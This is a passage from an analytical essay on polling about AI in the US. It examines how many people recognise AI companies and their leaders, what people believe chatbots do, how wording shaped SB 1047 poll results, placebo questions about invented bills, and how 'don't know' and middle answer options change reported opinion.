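|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 74% | 20 | 8.5 | 10 |
| Nvidia | 54% | 25 | 25.5 | 7 |
| Anthropic | 47% | 26 | about 12 | 20 |
| DeepSeek | 42% | about 12 | about 12 | 8 |
| xAI | 15% | about 12 | about 12 | no substantial gap |

Education doesn't explain why Democrats were so much more likely to know Anthropic. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, had almost the same education gap as Anthropic but a party gap only a third as large. A likelier reason is that Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense was in the news around that time, and Democrats may have paid more attention to a company quarrelling with the Trump administration.

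The results by age suggest that tick-box lists can understate what people know. Voters aged 18 to 30 were 8 to 14 points less likely than those aged 65 or over to say they had heard of the five big technology companies. Some young voters probably hurried through the list, since it is hard to believe that one in ten has never heard of Google or Apple. If so, the survey also understates how many young people know the AI companies. Young voters were still 13 points more likely than the oldest group to say they had heard of OpenAI, and 29 points more likely to say they had heard of DeepSeek.

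Some people who don't recognise a company know its product. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 51% of 1,690 adults had heard of Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, and 90% had heard of OpenAI's ChatGPT. Verasight, a US polling company, printed the maker's name beside each product and added Elon Musk's name for Grok, which must have helped. The two surveys also differed in other ways. Recognition of DeepSeek, whose company and chatbot share a name, was 42% in the first survey and 31% in the second. But that gap is much smaller than the one between xAI and Grok, so a pollster who wants opinions on Musk's AI company would do well to mention the chatbot.

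Fewer people know who runs these companies. Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) found that 50% of 2,000 adults surveyed in April 2026 said they were not familiar with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Another 24% chose "neither favorable nor unfavorable", and 26% had a favorable or unfavorable view. The other half probably did not all know who he was, because only 47% of registered voters had heard of Anthropic a month earlier, and it would be odd if more people knew the chief executive than the company. Many of those who gave the neutral answer had probably never heard of him.

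In September 2026, Amodei and other AI leaders called for companies to slow down, and the call was widely reported. Yet Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports that in a survey from 1 to 5 October, 83% of Americans were unfamiliar with Amodei and 65% with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Americans are unlikely to have forgotten Amodei since April. Navigator's figures for each man add up to about 100% without a neutral group, so people with no view of him were probably counted as unfamiliar. It is fairer to compare the share who gave either a favourable or an unfavourable opinion of Amodei, which was 26% in April and 18% in October. Even that fall may not be real, because different pollsters drew the two samples. Still, there is no sign that weeks of headlines had made him well known.

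People can have a general view on an issue without knowing about a particular episode. In June, Verasight asked respondents if they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a particular model was safe, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. When it asked who should generally have the final say in such disputes, only 35% were unsure, and 49% chose the government.

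### What people think a chatbot does

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research asked 2,301 adults multiple-choice questions about chatbots. Mishra (2026) analysed the full published data in *How do people think AI works?* Most respondents, 86%, knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text. But when asked what a chatbot is doing when it answers, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a human in the background writes the reply. Only 28% chose the correct option, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Picking one of the four at random would give 25%. Regular users did no better, at 27%.

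The popular wrong answer is understandable, since by then many chatbots could search the web before replying. Mistakes about how AI learns to write probably matter more for questions about risk. On that question, 39% correctly said that it reads huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers wrote rules for how to write and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions. A model's behaviour comes from training, and its makers cannot work it out just by reading the code. But someone who believes that programmers wrote the rules will naturally assume that they can find and change whichever rule caused a failure.

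Mishra worries that people who believe in the database will trust chatbots' answers too much. The hallucination survey, from two months later, is somewhat reassuring, because many of these people probably also know that chatbots make mistakes. If 45% of adults believe in the database and 74% know that a definitive answer might be wrong, at least 19% must hold both beliefs, which is more than four in ten of those who believe in the database. In the hallucination survey, 68% also rejected the claim that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up.

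In early 2020, well before ChatGPT, Calice, Bao and colleagues gave 2,700 US adults a broader test of nine true-or-false statements about AI (*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). The average respondent got about 3.9 right and 2.4 wrong, and answered "don't know" to the other 2.7. Random guessing on all nine would have produced 4.5 correct answers on average.

Wrong answers can be used to estimate how many of the right ones were luck. If people who guess are right half of the time, then every wrong guess has, on average, one lucky guess to match it, and:

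share who knew = share right − share wrong

By this formula, the average respondent knew about 1.5 of the nine answers. The table applies it to four of the statements.

| Statement | Right | Wrong | Don't know | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police use of AI can lead to systematic targeting of some neighbourhoods (true) | 63.3% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 51.5 |
| President Trump signed an order to increase AI research and development (true) | 35.4% | 22.5% | 42.2% | 12.9 |
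| Federal law bars financial institutions from using AI in lending decisions (false) | 29.4% | 29.0% | 41.6% | 0.4 |
| AI research began in the early 2000s (false) | 27.6% | 40.4% | 31.9% | −12.8 |

The answers on lending are what one would expect if practically nobody knew the law and everyone who chose an answer guessed. In the last row, the formula gives a negative share of people who knew the answer, which is impossible, so respondents were not guessing evenly. Either many of them sincerely believed that AI research was that recent, or people who didn't know tended to say "true". Results from the full set of nine statements give some support to the second explanation, since an average of 49% were right about the true statements and 36% about the false ones. If people did tend to say "true", the estimate that 12.9% knew about Trump's order is too high.

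People did not think they knew much, either. Fewer than 15% called themselves mostly or very informed about the science of AI, its uses, its impacts or the legal questions it raised. For the legal questions, the figure was about 10%. The October 2025 survey also came from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, but its factual statements were all about hallucinations, so the two sets of scores don't show whether Americans have learned more about AI since 2020.

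### Laws

In 2020, the two statements about federal policy drew more "don't know" answers than any of the other seven. There is little recent evidence on laws, and published figures on whether people have heard of a named AI law are hard to find, even for SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier labs.

The nearest recent figure comes from the autumn of 2026, when President Trump held a summit with technology companies and signed an order that officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence". In October, 59% of Americans told Navigator Research that they had heard little or nothing about the order or the summit; the report's wording doesn't make clear which. That figure includes people who had heard a little, so fewer than 59% were entirely unaware. But news of a president renaming a technology spreads easily, and people would probably have heard less about a bill on testing procedures.

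More commonly, a pollster describes a bill and then asks for an opinion on it. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for AI regulation, did this in June 2026 with the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. In AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), 1,007 likely voters read who had introduced the bill, what it would do, and one argument on each side. Afterward, 69% supported it and 14% opposed it, but the result doesn't show how many of the supporters had heard of the bill before the survey. A poll released that month by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, has the same limitation. In one California congressional district, 56% of respondents opposed their congressman's efforts to weaken the state's laws on catastrophic risk from AI, but they could oppose this without having known that the laws existed.

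### One California bill in three descriptions

When respondents know a bill only from the pollster's description, the pollster has a lot of influence over the result. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, is a well-documented case. The American Prospect, a US magazine, explained at the time that the bill covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model, more than the estimated cost of any known model. These developers would have had to write plans to prevent mass damage or casualties. The state's attorney general could have sued if a model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety and its developer had ignored its own plan or fallen short of the industry's best practices. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

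AIPI polled 1,000 Californians about the bill in July, and the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gives the results. In August, the firm Bold Decision polled 1,005 likely voters for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. Rosenblatt (2024) gives the questions and results in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*. By September AIPI had been criticised for its polling on the bill, and it wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports how 1,018 likely voters answered them.

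| | July (AIPI) | August (Chamber of Commerce) | September (AIPI and Ball) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bill would do | Require safety tests; make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions | Create a state agency to determine how AI models can be developed; fine companies that disobey it | Require safety protocols, audits and certification; create a state board; let the attorney general sue |
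| Whom it would affect | Companies that develop advanced AI | "Small startup companies" | Developers of large AI models |
| Argument for | Future AI could aid cyberattacks and biological weapons | None | Future AI could aid cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Argument against | Red tape, less innovation, companies leaving, harm to small and open-source developers | Companies, investment and jobs leaving California | Power concentrated in fewer companies, harm to open-source AI |
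| Support | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose | 20% | 46% | 25% |

If the July and August samples represent the same public and nobody changed their mind in between, at most 28% of Californians would have supported the bill under both descriptions. At least 31% would therefore have supported it under AIPI's description but not under the Chamber's. The true share whose answer depended on the description may well have been larger.

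A real change of opinion doesn't plausibly explain the difference between the polls. According to The American Prospect, AIPI found 65% support in early August, a few days before the Chamber's poll, and 70% later that month. Support would have had to fall by 37 points in about a week and then recover completely.

None of the three descriptions mentioned the $100 million threshold, but only the Chamber's implied that the bill was aimed at small startups. The Chamber told the magazine that its question came directly from the bill's language on penalties. The bill contained penalties, but a startup could incur them only if it had spent more than $100 million on a single model. Just before the question, Bold Decision had told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years, and had asked how important it was for the state to lead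 the industry. Respondents then read that laws like SB 1047 might drive investment and jobs away. In Zaller and Feldman's terms, the pollster had put a consideration against the bill at the top of people's minds and offered none in its favour.

Mentioning a state agency cannot have been enough to turn people against the bill. In AIPI's July poll, 53% supported a new state division to oversee developers and 13% opposed it. Requiring safety measures was more popular, with 74% in support and 5% opposed. The September description included both a state board and lawsuits by the attorney general, and 62% supported the bill. The Chamber's result must have depended mostly on its question mentioning startups and a threat to jobs while leaving out the case for the bill.

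AIPI's wording was fairer, but also slanted. The July description contrasted biological weapons with red tape and had opponents accusing the bill's supporters of "fear mongering", which makes the opponents sound dismissive. The September description gave the bill's official title, which begins "Safe and Secure Innovation". Ball's involvement makes the September poll the most credible of the three. In it, the bill's supporters led by 37 points after the first description, by 26 when respondents chose between fuller arguments from the two sides, and by 15 when they saw lists of the prominent people and groups on each side. These were different questions, so the shrinking lead doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, but it is a reason not to treat 62% as fixed.

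Bold Decision asked how much people had heard about AI, and 42% said "a lot", but it published no question about whether they had heard of SB 1047, so we don't know how many had. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), commissioned by a co-sponsor of the bill, reports that 80% of registered voters nationwide wanted Newsom to sign it. Most of those voters lived in other states and had little reason to follow a bill in Sacramento, so it is especially hard to believe that most were drawing on prior knowledge.

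In AIPI's July poll, respondents were less sure what politicians should do about the bill than whether they supported it. While 59% supported the bill, 52% thought Newsom should sign it and 47% thought their own representatives should vote for it. Opposition fell from 20% on the bill itself to 15% on the representatives' vote, and the share who were not sure rose from 22% to 38%.

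## Asking about companies and laws that do not exist

When someone tells a pollster that they have heard of Anthropic, or that they support an AI bill, the pollster cannot easily check. A placebo question asks about a company, term or law that does not exist, so every claim to know it is false and every opinion on it is a nonattitude. In a drug trial, patients who take a sugar pill show how many would have recovered without the drug. Similarly, a placebo question shows how many people would have claimed to know a company, or taken a side on a bill, even if it were not real. Placebo questions are meant for people who answer in good faith, such as Ruth, whereas Mercer's trap questions are not.

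### The Public Affairs Act and its successors

In 1947, a market researcher called Sam Gill reported that 70% of respondents had chosen one of four opinions about the Metallic Metals Act, a law he had made up. None of the four options was "don't know". More careful experiments followed around 1980.

George Bishop, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975 should be repealed. The act did not exist, but a third of respondents gave an opinion. Bishop called these answers "pseudo-opinions". The University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019), a notice about a magazine story that mentions the survey, attributes them to social pressure.

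Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real bills that almost nobody knew. For example, interviewers said that Congress had been considering the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978 and asked whether the respondent favoured or opposed it. According to *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of this research, 26% to 31% offered opinions. In another version, interviewers added "or do you not have an opinion on that issue?", and the share fell to 10% or less, according to *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982).

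Sturgis and Smith (a different Smith) applied the idea in Britain in *Fictitious issues revisited* (2010). In a 2006 face-to-face survey, interviewers told respondents that Parliament was considering either a Monetary Control Bill or an Agricultural Trade Bill, neither of which existed there. Respondents then chose one of five answers on a card, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose".

| Experiment | Subject | Took a side | Took a side when offered "no opinion" | Likeliest to take a side |
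|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop and colleagues | Public Affairs Act (invented) | 33% | About 10% | Less educated and Black respondents |
| Schuman and Presser | Agricultural Trade Act, Monetary Control Act (real but obscure) | 26% to 31% | 10% or less | Less educated and Black respondents |
| Sturgis and Smith | Monetary Control Bill (invented) | 15% | Not tested | People interested in politics |
| Sturgis and Smith | Agricultural Trade Bill (invented) | 11% | Not tested | People interested in politics |

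The British figures are lower partly because the card had a neutral middle answer. Between a fifth and a quarter of respondents chose it, many of them probably to avoid admitting ignorance. YouGov later asked the British public about the Public Affairs Act. Jones reports in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* that when the question named no party, 9% wanted to repeal the act and 9% wanted to keep it. Men were twice as likely as women to have a view.

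The American finding on education is odd, because less educated people usually say "don't know" two or three times as often as college-educated people. Smith's *Educated Don't Knows* shows that this pattern reversed for the obscure and invented bills. Less educated people may have been more confused about the issues, more willing to guess, or under more pressure to hide what they thought was their ignorance. But the reversal disappeared when interviewers offered a no-opinion option. This suggests pressure more than confusion, since the option did not make anyone better informed.

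In Britain, interest in politics affected whether people took a side, but education did not. On the agricultural bill, each step up the scale of self-reported interest raised the odds of taking a side by about 150%. People who did better on a three-question political quiz were less likely to take a side, though this effect was weaker. Interest also mattered more when interviewers asked about it before they asked about the bill, presumably because people who have just claimed to follow politics feel obliged to have an opinion. A poll that opens by asking how closely people follow news about AI may therefore collect more answers to later questions about AI bills from people who have no real opinion on them.

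### Invented opinions or reasonable guesses

Converse would have expected people to answer a question about an invented law at random. Smith distinguishes three things that they might really be doing. Some confuse the law with a real one, though this seems to be rare. Others choose an answer blindly to avoid saying "don't know". Many work out what the law probably does from its name, and then answer in line with their general views. Someone who supported the Monetary Control Act might have reasoned like this:

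1. I support programmes to curb inflation.
2. The Monetary Control Act is a programme to curb inflation.
3. So I support the Monetary Control Act.

The reasoning is valid, but the second premise is a guess from the name, and it was wrong. The act dealt with bank regulations.

There is good evidence that many people guess this way. Schuman and Presser's respondents made asides that showed they had a real issue in mind, and their answers correlated with their confidence in government. In Britain, Labour supporters were more likely than others to favour the invented agricultural bill. Sturgis and Smith suspect that these supporters thought it concerned aid and debt relief for poor countries, which was in the news at the time. Yea-saying might explain why supporters of the monetary bill outnumbered opponents by two to one, but it can't easily explain the difference between parties or why the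 agricultural bill split respondents evenly.

YouGov's 9% on each side looks more like people answering at random. However, the name "Public Affairs Act" gives people almost nothing to guess from, and they could also have split evenly because they guessed different things.

If people are guessing, their answers still contain information, but about something other than the bill. Smith imagines a staunch conservative who opposes raising the minimum wage without knowing what a minimum wage is, because "increase" suggests more government involvement. This person could fairly be said to have an attitude toward government but none toward the minimum wage. People also give opinions on real issues they don't understand. In a 1956 study that Smith reviews, between 14% and 47% of people who could not define a term in a question still gave an opinion on it.

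So the two readings are less opposed than they seem, because such an answer is new but draws on older opinions, as Ruth's yes to the testing bill did. In a poll on AI, it matters who supplied the information people guess from. If a pollster asked Ruth about a "Frontier AI Safety Act" without describing it, she would probably guess that it made AI safer and say yes. But a bill's sponsors choose its name, and they could give the same name to a weak bill that replaced stricter state laws. Her yes could not show whether she would prefer that bill or the one she had imagined.

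### Why 2% claim one invented name and 12% another

Surveys that ask whether people have heard of something can include placebos too. In the YouGov survey by Alvarez and colleagues, 1.8% of voters claimed to know Moros, an invented company. Researchers at Rethink Priorities included an invented term, "globally neutral advocacy", in a survey about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Over 12% of people claimed to have heard of it.

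The most likely explanation is that some invented names sound more plausible than others. Most people know all three words in "globally neutral advocacy" and can imagine what they might mean together, so they may believe they have come across the phrase before. Some may also think they have heard of a term if they can work out its meaning, even when the instructions say otherwise. "Moros", by contrast, suggests nothing in particular to most English speakers.

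De Geus and Green (2021), in *Attention! The meanings of attention to politics in surveys*, show how much the name can matter within a single survey. Just after the May 2019 elections to the European Parliament, they asked 9,426 people in Britain which of 12 political parties they had heard of. Five of the parties were invented:

| Invented party | Said they had heard of it |
|---|---|
| The Men's Equality Party | 5% |
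| The Pro-Business Alliance | 10% |
| Friends of the Environment | 14% |
| The Leave Means Leave Party | 16% |
| The Remain Party | 37% |

Brexit dominated those elections, and a new Brexit Party had just won them, so respondents could reasonably suppose that a Remain Party existed. Some may have been thinking of Change UK, a real party that campaigned to stay in the European Union. As in the experiment with invented bills, among people who knew little about politics, those who reported paying more attention to it were more likely to say they recognised parties that did not exist.

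The format of the question probably explains less. Alvarez and colleagues let people tick the companies they knew, so anyone who skipped Moros counted as not having heard of it. Asking for a yes or no on each name may draw more false claims. When De Geus and Green tried a tick-box list in a pilot, recognition of the Remain Party was 31% instead of 37%. The same proportional drop would lower 12% only to about 10%.

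Differences between the samples could account for more of the gap. In Pew's unfiltered opt-in sample, 6% claimed to use the invented platform Fizzypress, so a similar share of bogus respondents could produce half of the 12% even if nobody made an honest mistake. Young adults in the YouGov survey were about 3 points more likely than those aged 65 or over to say they had heard of Moros. This may reflect bogus respondents posing as young adults, or real young adults ticking boxes carelessly. The 3-point difference is far too small to explain young adults' 29-point lead in recognising DeepSeek.

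### Correcting an awareness figure

Researchers can use the placebo result to estimate how many people really know a company. Suppose that a share of people know it and say so, and that some of the others falsely claim to. Then:

observed share = true share + (1 − true share) × false-claim rate

Rearranging gives the correction:

true share = (observed share − false-claim rate) ÷ (1 − false-claim rate)

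In the YouGov survey, 47% said they had heard of Anthropic. If 2% of people who hadn't heard of it falsely said they had, roughly the rate for Moros, the corrected share is 0.45 ÷ 0.98, or about 46%. With the 12% rate for "globally neutral advocacy", it is 0.35 ÷ 0.88, or about 40%. The choice of rate matters much more for obscure companies, because more people haven't heard of them and could falsely say they have. The 15% for xAI falls to 13% with the lower rate and only 3% with the higher one.

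The correction assumes that people who don't know a real company claim to know it as often as they claim to know the invented one. This assumption can fail badly. In the British survey of party names, 13% had heard of the Pirate Party, which is real. The corrected share would be slightly below zero using the false-claim rate for Friends of the Environment, and far below zero using the 37% rate for the Remain Party. A placebo works best when its name closely resembles the real one. The Men's Equality Party is a good match for the real Women's Equality Party, which 19% had heard of, and using it for the correction lowers that figure to about 15%.

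For Anthropic, 46% is probably closer to the truth than 40%, because the same voters saw Anthropic and Moros on the same list. But "Anthropic" resembles the familiar word "philanthropic", so it may attract more false claims than "Moros" does. The formula also doesn't account for people who know a company but don't tick it.

### A placebo test for an AI bill

A published test of this kind on an AI bill is hard to find, but one would be simple to run. A pollster could ask each respondent about one of three bills, chosen at random. The first would be the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which is real but probably obscure. The second would be an invented bill with an equally informative name, such as the "AI Auditor Protection Act". The third would also be invented, but with a name as vague as the one Bishop used, such as the "Computational Affairs Act". Before the survey, the pollster would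 have to search legislative records to make sure nobody had introduced a bill under either invented name.

Respondents would read only that Congress is considering the bill, then say whether they favour or oppose it. A random half of each group would also see a no-opinion option. The question should come before any others on AI or politics, so that earlier questions do not bring considerations to mind or make people feel they ought to have a view.

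Suppose that, without a no-opinion option, 40% took a side on the whistleblower bill, 34% on its invented twin and 12% on the vague invented bill. The correction formula would then give an estimate that about 9% of people (0.06 ÷ 0.66) had an opinion on the whistleblower bill beforehand. More than three quarters of those who took a side on it would have had no opinion beforehand. The gap between 34% and 12% would show how much people rely on the name. If the two invented bills drew equally many opinions, that would be evidence against the idea that people guess from names.

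With 3,000 respondents, each of the six groups would have about 500 people. That is plenty to detect a fall from 33% to 10% when people can say they have no opinion, but barely enough to detect the 6-point difference between the whistleblower bill and its twin, since anything much smaller could easily be due to chance.

The pollster should then ask those who took a side to explain in their own words what they think the bill would do. Coders who do not know which bill a person saw could sort the replies into confusion with a real bill, a guess from the name, and no idea. Since people can make up an explanation after answering, the survey should end with a general question about regulating AI companies. Those who want more regulation should favour the bill more often if people were guessing what it meant, but not if they were choosing blindly.

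Most AI polls describe the bill they ask about. A second experiment could therefore give everyone the same accurate summary of the whistleblower bill, but call it by its real name for half of them and by an invented name for the rest. AIPI found 69% support after such a description. If support were just as high under the invented name, the result would have come from the description rather than from anything people already knew about the bill.

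Finally, the pollster has to tell respondents about the deception, or some will go on believing that Congress is considering a law to protect AI auditors. Sturgis and Smith had interviewers reveal the deception only to respondents who said they did not know or had not heard of the bill, because they thought the news would embarrass those who had given an opinion. An online survey has no interviewer to be embarrassed in front of, so its last screen could tell everyone which bills were invented and why.

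## Offering "don't know" and a middle answer

When Schuman and Presser asked people about obscure bills, offering a no-opinion option removed most of the opinions they had collected without it. Little was lost, because almost nobody could have had a view on those bills beforehand. Some people do have a view about AI, so if a pollster offers the same option on an AI question, people with no opinion will choose it, but so will some who have one and don't make the effort to work it out.

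A question writer has four main choices. For the invented bill on testing frontier models, they look like this:

| Format | What Ruth would read |
|---|---|
| No way out | Do you support or oppose the bill? |
| No-opinion option | Do you support or oppose the bill, or are you not sure? |
| Filter question | Do you have an opinion on the bill? (If yes:) Do you support or oppose it? |
| Middle category | Do you support the bill, oppose it, or neither support nor oppose it? |

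A filter question probably removes the most people, since respondents have to claim an opinion before they can give one. In *Some Reflections on "Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls"*, Groeneman (2011) says pollsters may leave out "don't know" if nearly everyone in the sample can reasonably be expected to have a view already. Otherwise they should include it, and Groeneman thinks this is the more common case. By that rule, a question about AI and jobs might do without the option, but a question about a frontier-lab bill needs it.

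### Does the option remove guesses or opinions?

Many pollsters ignore that rule because of a 2002 study by Krosnick and colleagues, *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*. They analysed nine experiments from three household surveys, comparing people who were offered a no-opinion option with people who were not. If the option removes guesses, the remaining answers should be more consistent over time and respond more sensibly when the researchers change something relevant in the question. Krosnick and colleagues found no such improvement. People chose the option more often if they had little education, answered in secret instead of aloud, or put little effort into the survey, and when the question came late. The researchers concluded that the option mostly invites satisficing, and that pollsters who offer it lose real opinions.

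McClendon and Alwin (1993), in *No-Opinion Filters and Attitude Measurement Reliability*, had already tested filter questions in two telephone surveys around Akron, Ohio, and also found no gain in reliability.

The effect of asking a question late in the interview is the most persuasive of these findings, because people don't lose their opinions by the end of an interview. The effect of education is ambiguous, since people with less schooling may also know less about the issue. The consistency test has a weakness too, because yea-sayers with no opinion can repeat their answers, so removing them may not make the remaining answers look more consistent.

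In the main reply, *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024), Elkjær and Wlezien point out that the earlier experiments used face-to-face and telephone interviews from around 1990, whereas most polling now happens online. In late 2022 they asked 4,810 Americans on Prolific whether they supported or opposed eight policies, none of them about AI. A random half saw "don't know" below the other answers. The other half did not see it but could skip any question.

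The half of respondents who weren't offered "don't know" left only 10 of 19,240 questions blank, or 0.05%. In the half who were offered it, 15% of responses were "don't know" or a skip, ranging from about 6% on the minimum wage to 38.5% on the estate tax. So a near-absence of missing answers in an online poll without a "don't know" option is not evidence that everyone had an opinion.

The option also lowered average support for the policies from 67.3% to 58.8% of all respondents, and three policies lost majority support. Opposition fell too, and among people who took a side, the balance shifted by only about 1 percentage point on average, which could be chance. The choice of format therefore matters a good deal for the claim that most Americans support a policy, but much less for the claim that supporters outnumber opponents.

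Offering "don't know" matters more among people who know little about politics. On the estate tax, the least informed split almost evenly when "don't know" was not offered. When it was, 56% chose it, and only 39% of the rest wanted to keep the tax. If all of that 56% had answered at random when "don't know" was not offered, the share for keeping the tax would have been about 45%, so guessing explains roughly 6 of the 10 points between the two versions. Chance variation could easily account for the rest. On three of the eight issues, however, removing "don't know" did not move the answers of the least informed toward an even split. They may have been relying on whatever considerations came to mind, as Zaller and Feldman would expect.

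Elkjær and Wlezien also estimated how people would have answered without a "don't know" option. On average, 37% of those who would have chosen "don't know" answered at random, and the other 63% had a preference. Among the least informed, 73% guessed, compared with 4% of the best informed. The estimate assumes that everyone who did not guess had a real preference, and that these preferences matched those of the people who took a side anyway. Even as a rough guide, it suggests that Krosnick and colleagues are right about well-informed people and Converse is closer to the truth about the others.

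Suppose a poll without a "don't know" option finds 60% for an AI bill and 40% against, and 30% of the sample would have chosen "don't know" if they could. If all of them guessed at random, they added about 15 points to each side, so only 45% of the public holds a view in favour and 25% holds one against. If only 37% of them guessed, about 54% of the public holds a view in favour. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that adds or removes a no-opinion option, or a middle answer, on a question about AI risk, so we don't know which estimate is closer to the truth.

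### The Annenberg panel

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked US citizens about AI twice in 2026. It interviewed 1,330 people between February and March and 1,320 in June and July, with 1,241 taking part both times. The polling company SSRS had recruited the panel from a random sample of addresses. Most members answer online and a few by phone. According to Su, Boote and Olzinski (2024), in *Institutions of Democracy National Panel Methods Report*, nobody failed the trap questions in the panel's first wave, so bogus respondents should not be a serious problem.

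The share who were "not sure" varied enormously, as Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows:

| Question | Not sure, spring | Not sure, summer |
|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose new data centres in your area | 0% | 0% |
| Has government done too little or too much to regulate AI? | 1% | 1% |
| AI's impact on the US over ten years | 9% | 8% |
| AI's impact on medical research | 10% | Not asked |
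| AI's impact on the economy | 17% | Not asked |
| AI's impact on household utility costs | 26% | Not asked |
| AI's impact on competition with China | 30% | Not asked |
| Should the federal government or the states lead on regulation? | 33% | Not asked |

In the summer, 68% of Americans said government has done too little, but Annenberg's published results don't show whether respondents saw "not sure" on both that question and the one about who should act. The results combine "don't know", "not sure" and refusals in one column, and they don't state which questions displayed a "don't know" or "not sure" option. Unless both questions displayed "not sure", it would be a mistake to conclude that Americans have made up their minds that government has done too little and are unsure only about who should act.

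Some questions probably showed a "don't know" option and others probably did not. On five questions, including those on regulation and data centres, the column never exceeds 1% of the full sample, while on all the others it is at least 7%. Elkjær and Wlezien also got rates near zero when they showed no such option. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, reports for Pew that many Americans are unsure about data centres or unfamiliar with them, so it is hard to believe that nobody in either Annenberg wave was unsure. The 1% on regulation probably reflects which answers were on the screen, and it can't be used to estimate how many people had thought about regulation.

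Comparisons among the impact questions are safer because the questions share a stem and scale. People were three times as likely to be unsure about China as about medical research, but the wording of the China item may explain part of that gap. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's first report on the spring wave, published in May, described the item as "Relations between the United States and China", and the August report changed this to competition. A positive impact on competition is harder to picture than one on relations, because it could mean that America wins or that the rivalry eases. Anyone who cites the 30% should first find out which phrase respondents read.

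### Federal or state

In the spring wave, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% wanted state governments to, and 33% were not sure. Dropping the unsure gives the federal government 52 ÷ (52 + 15), or 78%. Nobody can know what the unsure would have said if they had been made to choose, but their answers can only move the result so far:

lowest possible share = share who chose it

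highest possible share = share who chose it + share not sure

For the federal government these limits are 52% and 85%. Where the result would fall between them depends on what one assumes about the unsure:

| If the unsure had to choose | Federal government |
|---|---|
| All choose the states | 52% |
| All toss a coin | 68.5% |
| 37% toss a coin, the rest split like those who chose | 74% |
| All split like those who chose | 78% |
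| All choose the federal government | 85% |

The third row uses Elkjær and Wlezien's estimate, which comes from other issues. The federal government leads in every row, so the ranking is secure, although the 3.5-point margin of error could put the lowest figure just below half. The size of the lead is very uncertain. Among Republicans, 47% chose the federal government and 37% were unsure, so its share could be anywhere from 47% to 84%, and whether it has a majority depends on how the unsure would answer.

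Annenberg's press release, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), reports the 52% but omits the 33% who chose "not sure". Readers are likely to assume that the other 48% preferred the states, but only 15% did. The question also had no option for people who want the two levels of government to share the job, or want neither to do it, so some of them may have chosen "not sure" even though they had a clear preference.

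### People in the middle

A middle category would have given those people an answer to choose, but people choose it for different reasons. In Annenberg's summer wave, 35% expected AI's impact on the country to be equally positive and negative. That answer would be accurate for Ruth, who has her brother's lost job and her father's illness in mind. Someone who has never thought about AI could also choose it because it sounds reasonable and commits them to nothing. Similarly, many of Sturgis and Smith's respondents chose the neutral answer when asked about invented bills.

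Some pollsters merge "don't know" with the middle answer. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked more than 3,200 adults how they would feel about a local data centre and labelled the midpoint of the scale "No Opinion". It found 65% opposed and fewer than one in five in favour. A person who had weighed the jobs against the electricity bills and was still undecided had to choose "No Opinion".

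Two polls from March 2026 suggest how much a middle answer can change a headline. Gallup (2026) asked 1,000 adults by telephone whether they favoured or opposed an AI data centre in their area, and offered no middle answer. Annenberg's spring question was similar but included "neither".

| | Gallup | Annenberg |
|---|---|---|
| Favour or support | 27% | 21% |
| Neither | Not offered | 30% |
| Oppose | 71% | 49% |
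| No opinion or not sure | 3% | 0% |
| Opponents as a share of those who took a side | 72% | 70% |

One pollster could report that seven in ten Americans were against a local data centre, and the other that fewer than half were. But the results are almost identical among people who took a side, as they would be if "neither" had drawn supporters and opponents in proportion to their numbers.

But the middle answer can't explain the whole 22-point gap. It should mainly attract people with weak views, yet 48% were strongly opposed in the Gallup poll and only 31% in Annenberg's. Gallup's interviewers read the answers aloud, and more people probably chose "strongly oppose" because they heard it last. The interviewers had also asked earlier how much respondents worried about the environmental impact of AI data centres, which may have reminded them of a reason for opposition. An experiment that changed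 only the middle answer would show how much of the gap it caused.

The middle answer also matters when a pollster reports a change. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 49% to 61% between the two waves. Over the same months, "neither" fell by 5 points and support fell by 7, so the rise was not only due to undecided people becoming opponents.

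### Who says "don't know" about AI

People don't say "don't know" at random, so dropping those answers can bias the results as well as make them less precise. In Annenberg's spring wave, 13% of people aged 65 or over were unsure about AI's impact on the country, compared with 5% of those aged 30 to 49, and non-users were unsure more often than heavy users. On the federal or state question, 37% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats were unsure.

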